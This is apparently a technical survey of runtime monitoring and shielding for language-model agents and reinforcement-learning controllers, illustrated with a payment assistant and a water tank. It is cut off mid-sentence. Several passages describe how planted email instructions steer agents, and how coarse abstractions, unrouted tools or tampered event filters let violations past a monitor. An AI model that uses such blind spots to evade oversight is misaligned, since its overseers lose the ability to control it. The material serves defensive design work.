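# Choosing the abstraction a runtime monitor watches when the agent's behavior space is unbounded

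## What a runtime monitor sees of an agent

A runtime monitor is a program that runs beside another system, receives a record of what that system does, and checks the record against a rule. The technique comes from software and hardware engineering, and researchers now apply it to agents, systems in which a trained policy or a language model chooses the actions.

Consider a payment assistant: a language model with three tools, which read the user's mail, look up past transactions and send money. The user wants a guarantee that no money leaves the account unless they have confirmed the payment. The model alone can't guarantee this, because the mail it reads comes from strangers. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes how an instruction planted in an email can steer an agent through a chain of tool calls that each look ordinary.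 The harm is often visible only in the whole chain. For example, a transfer may be dangerous because of where the agent got the payee, which the transfer call alone doesn't show.

The *history* of a run is all the prompts, messages, tool calls and results so far. The *trace* is the sequence of events the monitor records from the run. The *controller* is whatever chooses the actions, here the language model. The *rule* is the requirement the monitor checks.

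### One run instead of all runs

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines runtime verification as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. A monitor examines only the run it observes. Model checking is a more ambitious alternative that automatically examines every run allowed by a model of the system, to prove the system correct before it runs.

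Monitoring is a much smaller problem than model checking. A monitor checks whether one word belongs to a language, while a model checker checks whether one language contains another. For nondeterministic finite automata, the first problem is complete for NLOGSPACE and the second for PSPACE, which is a strictly larger class. For agents, the more useful difference is that a monitor needs no model of the system and so, as Leucker and Schallhart point out, works on a black box.

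A drawback of runtime monitoring is that each verdict covers only one run. A thousand compliant payments do not prove that the next one will comply, and the monitor can detect a violation only when it occurs.

At present there is little alternative to monitoring language models at runtime. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) calls formal verification before deployment impractical for them because their reasoning is opaque, their behavior is random and developers keep updating them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, takes the same view of whole pipelines that contain a language model, and treats runtime verification as a complement to proof rather than a substitute. The problem predates language models. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) observes that nobody knows a learning system's behavior in advance, so nobody can verify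 its safety upfront, even if it is safe.

Proving the monitor correct is still practical, because it is a far smaller program than the agent. Kekatos and colleagues cross-check some of their results with VeriMon, a monitor with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Such a proof guarantees that the monitor applies the rule correctly to the events it receives, but not that those events describe the run correctly, which is where most of the difficulty with agents lies.

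### Alarms and shields

Runtime verification in the strict sense only detects violations. A monitor that reads the payment assistant's log every night will report a theft accurately, but hours after the money has gone. Monitoring during the run helps, but the alarm can still come late if the assistant carries on while the monitor is still processing an event. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, calls monitoring *synchronous* when the system waits after each event until the monitor has processed it.

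A *shield* is a monitor that also blocks or replaces actions before they take effect. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning from earlier work on enforcing safety properties at run time. They computed shields in advance from a rule and a coarse model of the environment. Their shield has to plan ahead because blocking the last bad action can be too late. A car heading for a cliff, for example, must brake long before the edge. Payments are easier in this respect because the transfer itself is the violation, so the shield only has to block the transfer.

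*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) divides the actions in a trace into those a monitor can control and those it can only observe. The payment assistant's shield can block a transfer, but it can't stop a fraudulent email from arriving or time from passing.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) sets out conditions under which blocking prevents violations in an agent built from tools. Every effect has to pass through a point where the monitor can hold it. Checks and effects have to happen one at a time, so that the monitor evaluates each action against what has actually happened. The monitor has to reject every action that would break the rule, and an action must not go out if the monitor rejects it or fails. These conditions are hard to meet in real deployments, where one tool that a developer forgot to route through the monitor voids the guarantee.

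### Why the behavior space has no bound

Bartocci and colleagues introduce their subject with a traffic light, for which a monitor can have one event for each of the three colors. Assigning an event to every possible behavior doesn't work for the payment assistant.

An agent's history grows with every message, and a rule may depend on any part of it. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider gives the extreme case of a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values. Enforcing it requires memory that grows without limit. Schneider expected practical security rules to need only modest memory, and many rules for payments do. A daily spending limit, for example, needs one running total. But a rule that money may go only to accounts the user has paid before needs a list of those accounts, which gets longer over time.

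The arguments of a tool call are unbounded too. A payee's name or account number is an arbitrary string, so no finite list of forbidden payees is complete. Partly for this reason, Kekatos and colleagues chose a monitoring language that can express a rule covering every payee and match the strings in one event against those in another.

The hardest problem in practice may be that an agent can produce the same effect in many ways. Schneider's standard example is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if the event "Send" covers every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". If the assistant's payment tool can also edit scheduled payments, changing the account number on next week's rent can send money to a thief without a new transfer call. A controller that can write and run code can produce an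 effect in more ways than anyone can list.

Bartocci and colleagues note that there are potentially infinitely many ways to describe an event, and that usually only a small finite set is of interest. The monitor's designer has to choose that set, which, together with the data fields each event carries, is the *event vocabulary*. This choice is part of writing the rule, since a rule can refer only to events in the vocabulary.

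### From a history to a few features

The evidence can come from four places:

- A monitor can read the text that goes into and comes out of the model, as do the content filters that *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists among common guardrails.
- It can read tool calls and their arguments, as AgentSpec and similar rule languages do.
- It can read effects on the system, such as the entry that a completed transfer leaves in the bank's ledger.
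- It can read the network's internal activations, for example by flagging neuron activity outside the range that the training data produced, one of the methods in Könighofer and colleagues' survey.

An agent's text is poor evidence of what the agent did. *AgentLTL* (2026) illustrates this with two runs that end in the same answer, though the agent searched and read files first in one and made no retrieval calls in the other. A filter on the answer can't distinguish them. For the same reason, Ferrando does not accept a model's statement that someone has approved an action as evidence of approval.

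Whatever the source, a function called the *abstraction map* reduces the history to the few features that the monitor reads. A true-or-false feature is a *predicate*, and the values of all the features at one moment make up the *abstract state*. Ferrando's system reduces each event in two stages. A projection picks out the fields that the monitor may read, and an abstraction turns those fields into the monitor's input, such as a set of true-or-false values. Either stage may drop the event. The monitor keeps what matters from earlier events in its own memory.

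Take three predicates for the payment assistant. *Mail read* is true once the assistant has opened any message. *Confirmed* is true once the user has confirmed this payment. *Sending* is true while a transfer call is waiting for permission. Here is a short history with its abstract states:

| Step | What happens | Mail read | Confirmed | Sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user asks the assistant to pay the electricity bill that came by mail | no | no | no |
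| 1 | The assistant opens the bill: 84 euros, account ending in 4471 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | It looks up past transactions and finds earlier payments to that account | yes | no | no |
| 3 | It shows the user the amount and account, and the user agrees | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | It calls the transfer tool, and the shield holds the call | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | The shield releases the call and the bank completes the transfer | yes | yes | no |

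Three predicates allow at most eight abstract states, however long the history becomes, and this run visits four of them. The lookup at step 2 doesn't change the abstract state, so a run that skipped it would reach step 4 in the same state. This monitor therefore cannot enforce a rule that the assistant must check past transactions before paying.

Kekatos and colleagues show the same kind of reduction on a recorded run with four calls: a database search, a read, a request to confirm a deletion, and the deletion. Their map discards the search and the read. The monitor receives only an approval followed by a destructive action, and it raises no alert.

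A component called the *labeler* decides which predicates are true. It may be a program, a classifier or another language model. A few lines of code that read the tool's name are enough to label *sending*. *Confirmed* is harder to label. If the user types "fine, go ahead" after the assistant has mentioned two bills, the labeler has to work out which payment the user meant.

### Always, eventually and once

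The usual notation for rules about the order of events is linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic.

*Always*, written G or as a square, means that a condition holds now and at every later step. *Eventually*, written F or as a hollow diamond, means that it holds now or at some later step. *Once in the past*, or *once*, means that it held at some step up to now. *Reelay* (2026), which describes a monitoring tool of that name, counts the current step as part of the past. Ferrando writes *once* as O, *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) uses P, and Kekatos and colleagues use a filled diamond.

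With these the user's rule becomes

G (sending → O confirms)

or, in words: always, if a transfer is waiting, then at some point up to now the user confirmed it. Here *confirms* is true only at the step where the user agrees, step 3 in the table, and the operator does the remembering. The table's predicate *confirmed* is simply "once confirms", with the memory moved into the abstraction map.

A rule that uses plain "once" accepts an approval of any age. A designer who wants a recent approval can add a limit, measured in steps or clock time. One of Ferrando's example rules requires an approval within the last six steps that the monitor received. If the abstraction map discards steps taken since the approval, the approval looks more recent than it is. Kekatos and colleagues also use clock-time limits, such as consent within the past 24 hours, which require timestamps in the trace.

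Operators that look back suit a shield, because their truth value is known at the moment of the call. The truth value of operators that look forward may depend on events that haven't happened yet. Leucker and Schallhart therefore give monitors a third verdict, "inconclusive", for traces that could still go either way. For example, a run with no unconfirmed transfer so far is inconclusive under "always", because a later transfer could still violate the rule.

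### Safety properties, misses and false blocks

A *safety property* is a rule whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps and cannot be undone by later ones. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, put this formally. Let P be the set of runs that obey the rule. P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is a step i such that the first i steps of σ, followed by any continuation τ, still give a run outside P:

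σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[1..i] τ ∉ P

The user's rule passes this test because once an unconfirmed transfer has gone out, the run has broken the rule, even if the user later approves the transfer or the bank refunds the money. "The electricity bill eventually gets paid" fails the test because the assistant could still pay after any finite delay. Alpern and Schneider call such rules *liveness* properties.

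Schneider showed that a monitor which only watches a run and stops it can enforce only safety properties, because it has to judge each run in isolation, without knowledge of the future, and after a finite time. But such a monitor can't enforce every safety property. A rule that the assistant must pay within three days of the user's request is a safety property because it has a deadline. Basin and colleagues point out that a monitor can't stop time, so it can only record that the deadline has passed. It can enforce their example of a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the logins.

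A shield can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a violation it lets through, and a *false block* is a compliant action it stops. Basin and colleagues call the absence of misses soundness and the absence of false blocks transparency.

Suppose the labeler sets *confirmed* to true once the user has confirmed any payment. After step 5, the assistant opens a second email, a forged invoice for 900 euros, and calls the transfer tool again. The abstract state is yes, yes, yes, the same as at step 4, so the shield releases the money, which is a miss. The designer could reset *confirmed* to false whenever the assistant opens new mail. That would stop the forged invoice, but it would also cause a false block by stopping the electricity payment if the assistant opened a newsletter between steps 3 and 4.

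Misses alone are easy to eliminate. As Schneider notes, any stricter rule also enforces the original one, and the strictest rule forbids every run.

False blocks can also come from confusing attempts with effects. Suppose the monitor's rule is that the assistant must never *request* an unconfirmed transfer. If the shield refuses such a request, no money moves, but the rule stays broken for the rest of the run because the request was made. A shield that blocks whenever the rule is broken will then refuse even transfers the user has confirmed. Ferrando's remedy is to have the shield check only whether the current request is permissible given what has actually taken effect, and to have a separate audit monitor record failed attempts.

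Kekatos and colleagues measured missed attacks and false alarms on recorded runs of banking agents from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that use planted instructions. Their general rules, which require earlier approval for each type of risky action, fired on 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs. The false alarms occurred because the recorded runs contain no approval events, not because the logic was wrong. The condition "once approved" was therefore always false, and the monitor flagged ordinary payments along with the thefts.

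## What is lost when histories are grouped together

In the AgentDojo recordings, many thefts and many ordinary payments gave the monitor the same input, a payment with no approval before it. Rewriting the rule could not have separated them, because the monitor had no other information. A short proof shows that no monitor can distinguish histories that give it the same input.

A history's *abstract trace* is the sequence of abstract states it produces, and all histories with the same abstract trace form one group. A group is *mixed* if some of its histories obey the rule and others break it. For a shield, a history includes the call that is waiting for permission, and it counts as breaking the rule if releasing that call would break it.

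A monitor can check a rule exactly if and only if no group is mixed. Suppose a group contains a good history and a bad one. The monitor computes its verdict from the abstract trace, so it gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one of them. If no group is mixed, the monitor can give each group the verdict that fits all its members, and it is never wrong. (This second half assumes that a program can work out which groups are bad.)

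The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor computes its verdict, so a more sophisticated monitor that uses the same features makes the same kind of mistake.

Blocking a mixed group causes false blocks, and allowing it causes misses. A shield that must never miss a bad history has to block every mixed group, so it blocks an *over-approximation* of the bad histories, which includes every good history that shares a group with a bad one. A shield that must never block a good history can block only the groups whose histories are all bad. This *under-approximation* misses every bad history in a mixed group.

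Schneider had already observed in 2000 that operating system abstractions are a coarse vocabulary for security rules, so the rules often have to be approximate.

### An example with invented counts

Suppose the labeler is always right and the payment assistant makes 1,000 transfer calls. The user confirmed 900 of these payments and did not confirm the other 100. These counts are invented.

The first predicate is the loose one from before, that the user has confirmed at least one payment in this run. It is true for all 900 compliant calls and for 40 of the 100 violating ones. The other 60 violations come from runs in which the user confirmed nothing, so the shield can block them without blocking any compliant calls. It has to allow or block the remaining 940 calls as a group. Allowing them misses 40 violations, while blocking them also stops all 900 compliant calls, which leaves the assistant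 unable to pay anything.

The second predicate is true if the user has paid this account before. It splits the calls further:

| Confirmed some payment | Paid this account before | Compliant calls | Violating calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 850 | 4 |
| yes | no | 50 | 36 |
| no | yes | 0 | 15 |
| no | no | 0 | 45 |

The shield can now release only the calls in the first row. That leaves 4 misses, perhaps bills the assistant pays twice, and 50 false blocks, which are confirmed payments to new payees.

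A third predicate could remove all the mixed groups: "the account and amount in this call match a payment that the user confirmed and the assistant has not yet made". But this predicate is nearly the rule itself. A designer can always remove mixed groups by making the rule a predicate, but then the labeler has to check the whole rule.

### Coarser information never improves the trade-off

A shield with only the first predicate can also reduce its misses to four violations on average by randomly blocking 90% of the calls in its mixed group. But it then blocks 810 compliant transfers, compared with 50 for the shield with two predicates.

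Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves the general result as Theorem 2. Let I be the information the shield has when it decides, and let roc_I(β) be the lowest false-block rate that any decision procedure based on I can reach while missing at most a fraction β of violations. Random choices are allowed. If I is a coarser or noisier version of some other information I′, then

roc_I′(β) ≤ roc_I(β) for every β.

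A shield with more information can always match one with less by ignoring the extra information. The best procedure comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. It blocks groups from the highest ratio of violating to compliant calls to the lowest, stopping when the miss rate is low enough, and may have to choose at random which calls to block in the last group. In the table, the order is the two unconfirmed rows, then new accounts, then known accounts.

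Extra information can also make no difference. Suppose the second predicate were "today is an even-numbered date", and it split the mixed group into two halves, each with 450 good and 20 bad calls. The ratio of good to bad calls is the same in both halves, so the best trade-off doesn't change.

The theorem applies to the best possible use of the information, but in practice a particular classifier may do worse when it has more to read. The theorem also assumes that blocking one call doesn't affect what the agent proposes next. Ray shows that when blocking does affect later proposals, the trade-off over a whole run can be different.

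### Forgetting the order of events

The groups also depend on what the monitor remembers. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) studies monitors that remember which events they have allowed but not their order.

Fong proves that a monitor loses something when it stores only the set of past events and not their order. The proof uses four events and a rule that permits only the sequences *abcd* and *badc*, along with their beginnings. After *a* and *b* in either order, the monitor stores the same set. It must then allow *c* so that *abcd* can continue and *d* so that *badc* can continue, so it also accepts *abdc* and *bacd*, which the rule forbids.

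The same problem arises for the payment assistant if a rule requires the user to confirm after the last change to the amount. The rule allows "change, confirm, send" and forbids "confirm, change, send", but the set of past events is the same in both cases when the transfer call arrives.

A monitor that keeps only the set of past events can still enforce many real rules. One of Fong's examples is the Chinese Wall rule, under which a consultant who has opened one client's files may not open a competitor's. Another sorts programs by what they do. A program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files. Fong arranges such classes of rules in a lattice, with those enforceable by monitors that keep the full history at the top and those enforceable by monitors that keep no history at the bottom.

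Schneider points out that a monitor doesn't need to receive an event that would leave its state unchanged. For the user's rule, the assistant's lookup of past transactions is such an event, so a filter can drop it without affecting enforcement. But the filter then needs the same protection as the monitor, because an agent that can tamper with the filter can hide events the monitor needs.

### What a shield can enforce by blocking

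A shield has to decide before the run is over, which limits it further even when no group of finished runs is mixed. How much it is limited depends on what it can do besides blocking.

Schneider's monitors, which can enforce only safety properties, are the simplest. Each one simulates a *security automaton*, a state machine that reads every step the program is about to take. The monitor allows the step if the automaton has a transition for it and otherwise stops the program.

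In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) also let the monitor suppress an action without stopping the program, or insert an action of its own. Their later paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, works out what more this lets a monitor enforce when programs may run forever. An edit automaton can hold actions back, let the program continue as if they had happened, and release them once the whole sequence has become legal, as a database does with a transaction.

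An edit automaton can enforce every *renewal property* that a program can decide on finite runs and that a run with no actions satisfies. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. For example, an edit automaton can enforce "a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit" by holding back all actions until the audit. This requirement is a liveness property, not a safety property.

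Edit automata have limits too. For example, a rule might require a program to eventually close every resource it opens. A program that always opens the next resource before closing the last one obeys this rule, but from its first step on, it always has at least one resource open. A monitor that holds back actions until the run so far satisfies the rule would therefore never release any.

Holding back an action also works only if nobody outside needs it to happen before the monitor decides. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it.

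Ray starts from actions of this kind, which a shield can't take back. Theorem 1 in Ray fixes a set of predicates and a rule that at least one run obeys. A deterministic shield can enforce the rule with no misses and no false blocks if and only if two conditions hold:

- The rule is a safety property.
- A *register automaton* that can query those predicates recognizes the beginnings that have not yet broken the rule. A register automaton is a state machine with some extra memory for data.

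If both conditions hold, the shield runs the automaton and refuses any action that would take the automaton into a bad state. For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some infinite run breaks it even though every finite beginning of that run could still continue into a compliant one. A shield with no false blocks must allow each step, because the run could still comply after it, so the shield allows the whole run and misses the violation. Shields that substitute actions or decide at random have the same limitation.

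The theorem assumes that the set of predicates is fixed, that their values are correct, and that the shield has no other access to what the data mean. One of Ray's example rules forbids emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. If "contains personal data" is among the predicates, then under the theorem a shield can enforce the rule perfectly. In a real deployment, a fallible classifier supplies that value, so the shield can misapply the rule when the classifier is wrong.

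### Why no shield can guarantee a later confirmation

Ray's Proposition 1 uses the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" to separate shields from edit automata. This rule resembles the user's, but the confirmation comes after the payment.

Suppose the assistant proposes a payment that nobody has confirmed yet. If the shield blocks it and the confirmation would have come a minute later, the shield has stopped a compliant run. If the shield allows it and the confirmation never comes, the money is gone and the rule stays broken. The shield has to act before there is any way to tell which case applies. An edit automaton avoids this choice by holding the payment in a buffer until the confirmation arrives.

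A designer can require the confirmation before the payment, as the user's rule does, which turns the requirement into a safety property. Alternatively, the designer can make the payment reversible, for instance by having the tool create a draft that the bank executes only after confirmation. However, a language model reads the results of its tool calls, so if the tool reports the draft as a completed payment, the assistant may tell the user that the bill is paid.

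### Accounts, amounts and counters

Suppose the user also wants to cap payments at 500 euros per recipient per day. The mixed-group argument shows why a monitor can't enforce this limit by carrying a fixed number of true-or-false features from one step to the next.

With n accounts, there are 2ⁿ possible histories in which the assistant has today paid 500 euros to every account in some subset and nothing to the others. For any two of these histories, there is an account to which paying one more euro would exceed the cap after one history but not after the other. The monitor therefore has to distinguish all 2ⁿ histories, which takes at least n true-or-false features. Since the number of accounts has no limit, no fixed number of features is enough. The single predicate "this transfer would exceed the cap" would be enough for the verdict, but the labeler would then have to keep track of the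 total paid to each account.

A *register* stores a piece of data, such as an account number, so that the monitor can compare it with later ones. Registers alone can't add up amounts, so Ray's automata also have *keyed counters*, one for each combination of recipient and day, which start at zero. Before a transfer of v euros, the shield checks that the counter plus v is at most 500, and it adds v if the transfer goes ahead. Each day has its own keys, so no counter ever has to go down. The day has to come from a clock that the agent can't influence. Memory grows with the number of keys, but lookup time grows only logarithmically.

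Counters make a rule harder to analyze before deployment. A designer would at least want to know whether a rule can ever block anything, since a typo could produce one that never does. No algorithm can answer this for every rule in a language with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero (Ray's Theorem 6). Rules in such a language can simulate a two-counter Minsky machine, a simple computer that can carry out any computation. If the machine's halting state is the rule's bad state, an agent can break the rule if and only if the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. Enforcing the rule is still easy because the shield only has to follow the machine one step at a time.

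Theorem 7 describes a more restricted language in which the question has an answer. Its counters can only increase. Each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the amount in the current call, with a constant. An action that names a recipient can read and change only that recipient's counters and a fixed list of global counters.

The analysis is finite for two reasons. First, once a counter passes the largest constant it is tested against, its exact value no longer matters, because the counter never decreases. Second, if a run breaks a per-recipient rule, the payments to a single recipient are enough to break it, so the analysis needs to track only one recipient. The question is therefore in PSPACE, which means an algorithm can answer it using memory polynomial in the size of the input, though it may take a very long time.

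Spending caps, rate limits and "send nothing after the user revokes access" all fit this language. A rule that refunds to a customer must never exceed that customer's purchases does not, because it compares two counters. That rule may be easy to analyze by hand, but Ray notes that a language which allows such comparisons freely can become as expressive as one with counters that go down, which makes it undecidable again.

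### Rules that compare several runs

Each rule so far can be checked against a single run. But suppose the user wants mail they never mentioned to have no influence on whom the assistant pays. A trace may show that the assistant opened such a message and then paid an account. Whether the message affected the payment depends on what the assistant would have done in a different run, without the message.

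*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of such rules. An ordinary rule is a set of permitted runs, while a *hyperproperty* is a set of permitted systems, each of which is itself a set of runs. The paper's main example is *non-interference*, which requires that the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. For every run, the system must also have a run without those commands in which the other users observe the same things. The rule about stray mail has the same form. Another example is a limit on the mean response time over all runs, which allows a slow run if enough others are fast. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) adds requirements about knowledge and robustness to the class, and surveys the logics and monitoring algorithms developed for it.

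Blocking runs can break a rule of this kind, though it can never break a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no fixed way of choosing among them. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system complies. If a shield removes every run except those that output the secret bit, the system always leaks it.

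Some hyperproperties still reduce to ordinary monitoring. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if every violation can be demonstrated with at most k runs, the rule is equivalent to a safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. For the stray mail, k is two if the assistant is deterministic. One copy gets the message, the other doesn't, and both must make the same payments. If the assistant is a language model that samples its words at random, the copies may differ for reasons unrelated to the message. The second copy also needs a simulated bank. Finally, a monitor tests only the pair of runs it observes, while the theorem is about all pairs.

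The usual alternative is a stricter rule about single runs. Schneider notes that monitors which claim to prevent information flow all enforce such a rule. For example, the shield could refuse any transfer to an account number that came from a message the user didn't mention. This rule also over-approximates, since it blocks a payment that the assistant would have made anyway.

### Observations the monitor can't tell apart

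Unreliable inputs can also cause a monitor to group histories together. *Runtime Verification with Imperfect Information through Indistinguishability Relations*, by Ferrando and Malvone, starts from the standard monitoring assumption that a predicate missing from the trace is false. That assumption produced the false alarms in the AgentDojo recordings.

Ferrando and Malvone replace each predicate with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false". The designer then declares which predicates the monitor can't tell apart. Suppose the labeler confuses "the user approves" with "a pasted email contains an approval". The monitor counts the pair as true only when both are true, and as false only when both are false. If the user approves and there is no pasted email, one is true and the other is false, so "the user approves" is *undefined*.

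Their monitor has six verdicts. Three are final: satisfied, violated and undefined. The other three apply while the run is still open, and mean that every outcome remains possible, that a violation is ruled out, or that satisfaction is ruled out. A later paper, *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024), gives two results that transfer verdicts from such a monitor to one with perfect information.

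The method is more cautious than it needs to be. Suppose that in some of the grouped histories only the user approves, and in the rest only a pasted email contains an approval. The rule "the user approves or a pasted email contains an approval" holds in all of them. But the method evaluates each half of the "or" separately, finds both undefined, and returns undefined for the whole rule.

An "undefined" verdict is useful in an audit, where a person can investigate the case, but a shield with a transfer waiting still has to release or block it.

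## The finite models behind shields in reinforcement learning

A shield that has to plan ahead, like the one for the car heading for a cliff, needs a model of where each action can lead. The model has to be finite so that a program can search it. Researchers developed such shields for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards by trial and error.

### From a rule and a model to a game

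Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield in five steps:

1. An *observer function* maps each state of the environment to a label. It plays the role of the abstraction map, but it reads the current state instead of the whole history.
2. An *abstraction automaton* reads the sequence of labels and actions and describes how the environment can behave. It may allow behavior that never occurs, but it has to allow everything that does occur.
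3. A *rule automaton* reads the same sequence and enters an error state when the sequence breaks the rule.
4. The product of the two automata is a game whose states are pairs, with one state from each automaton. In every round the environment picks a label and the controller picks an action. The controller wins if the rule automaton never reaches the error state.
5. A program computes the *winning region*, the set of states from which the controller can win whatever the environment does. It starts with all states in which the rule is intact. It then deletes any state where every action could lead out of the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes.

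While the system runs, the shield tracks the current game state and permits only actions that keep the game inside the winning region. The environment is an opponent in this game, so the guarantee holds in the worst case and needs no probabilities.

### A storage tank by hand

Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-liter hot-water tank as their running example. Each second, an open valve lets in one to two liters, a closed valve lets in none, and up to one liter flows out. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and every valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The product game has 602 states.

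The example is easier to solve by hand with a smaller tank. Suppose the tank holds 7 liters, each valve setting must last two seconds, and all flows are whole liters. In one second the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 liters with the valve open, and falls by 0 or 1 liter with the valve closed. Levels 0 and 7 break the rule.

A game state consists of the level, the valve's position, and whether the valve must stay there for another second. With six safe levels, this gives 24 states. The first pass deletes three of them. At levels 5 and 6, the tank could overflow if the valve must stay open. At level 1, it could run dry if the valve must stay closed.

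The second pass deletes nothing, because in every remaining state some action is still safe. But the deleted states make some actions unsafe. At level 3 with the valve closed, opening it does no harm for one second, but the level could then be 5 with the valve stuck open. The shield therefore forbids opening at level 3. When the valve is free to move, the shield permits these actions:

| Level | Valve now open | Valve now closed |
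|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay open | open |
| 2 | stay open | either |
| 3 | either | stay closed |
| 4 | either | stay closed |
| 5 | close | stay closed |
| 6 | close | stay closed |

The same arithmetic explains the limits in the original example. Three seconds of inflow can raise the level from 93 to 99, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. Three seconds of outflow can lower it from 4 to 1, so the shield forbids closing the valve below 4. (Real levels aren't whole numbers, and hybrid-systems verification has methods for dividing them into cells.)

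The rule distinguishes only three cases: empty, full and in between. Those labels are enough for a monitor that raises alarms, but not for a shield. Even if the shield were given the starting level, the range of possible levels would widen every second, until opening the valve might cause an overflow and closing it might empty the tank. A shield therefore needs features that predict violations, and the rule may not include all of them.

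### Before or after the controller chooses

A shield can give the controller a list of permitted actions, or it can check the action the controller chooses and replace it if it is forbidden. Replacement also works for a finished controller that was not designed to work with a shield. If the controller ranks its options, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. A controller trained with replacement may never learn to avoid forbidden actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

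In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car learns to drive around a block. The car's state consists of its position and heading, but the shield reads only which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall. The shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed during training, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible given its abstraction. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and the run so far, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. The real environment may be different, so the block may be false. A coarser abstraction fits more environments, so it generally leads to more false blocks.

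### When the environment leaves the model

Suppose someone pours a three-liter bucket of water into the tank. The abstraction automaton rules out such a jump in the water level, so it enters a state reserved for behavior it rules out. The construction counts all such states as safe, even if the tank has overflowed. Otherwise the environment could defeat any controller by making a move that the abstraction excludes.

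In the tank game, Alshiekh and colleagues merge these states into a single "paradise state", from which the controller always wins. The shield permits every action in that state, so at run time it blocks nothing after the bucket. Its guarantee lasts only as long as the model is correct. A designer could at least have the system stop when it reaches this state, since getting there proves that the abstraction is wrong.

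### Shields that accept some risk

If every action carries some risk, no action is safe in the worst case. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) therefore work with probabilities. One of their test cases is the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. The researchers count how often ghosts make each move in small mazes, given the player's rough position relative to the ghost. They use these frequencies to model the game as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability.

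For one maze, the full model has about 10⁵⁰ states because it records which dots remain. The dots affect the score but not whether a ghost catches the player, so Jansen and colleagues drop them from the model, leaving a *safety-relevant quotient* of about 10¹² states.

The risk of action *a* in state *s* is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking *a*, if the controller makes the safest possible choices from then on. The shield permits *a* if

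δ · risk(s, a) ≤ min_b risk(s, b)

where δ is between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a risk of 2% and δ is 0.5, the shield permits actions with a risk of up to 4%. Because the threshold is relative, at least one action always passes. The shield looks only ten steps ahead, since the probability of being caught eventually is often one and errors in the model add up over time.

In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the player never won, with or without the shield. Looking ahead ten steps was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player.

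A shield that limits the risk of each action can still allow too much risk over a whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps, the last of which has an unavoidable 10% risk of disaster. In each of the first two steps, the controller may take a shortcut that adds another 10% risk. Taking only one shortcut gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. With δ at 0.5, the shield permits both, because it calculates the risk of each shortcut as if the controller will take the safest actions afterwards. A controller that takes both has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, which is too high if the rule allows at most 20%.

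Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can fully solve this problem. Suppose a controller enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and a disastrous one, and the rule allows a 50% risk of disaster. A controller that would choose the disastrous action in only one room satisfies the rule, while one that would choose it in both does not. The shield observes the controller in one room and has no information about what it would have done in the other. If the shield permits the disastrous action in both rooms, it allows a controller with a 100% risk. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a controller that would choose disaster only there and therefore satisfies the rule. The limit on mean response time in the previous section raises the same difficulty, because both rules apply across many runs and the monitor observes only one.

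A shield can still guarantee that the risk stays within the limit if it blocks some actions unnecessarily. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and add permissions from logged runs, keeping each one only if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. In a drone delivery task with a 20% limit, a reward-seeking controller had a 24% risk of crashing. A shield with a threshold for each action blocked none of its actions. The strictest shield removed the risk but permitted only 21% of the controller's actions, while the one built from logs permitted 66% and kept the risk at 20%. A version of the log-based shield that ignored the history permitted only 24% of the actions.

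### Which features the model can drop

Jansen and colleagues could drop the dots because the dots don't affect the ghosts. To see the general condition, write a full state as (x, y), where x holds the features the model keeps and y the ones it drops. Suppose the rule depends only on x. The quotient gives the correct risks if

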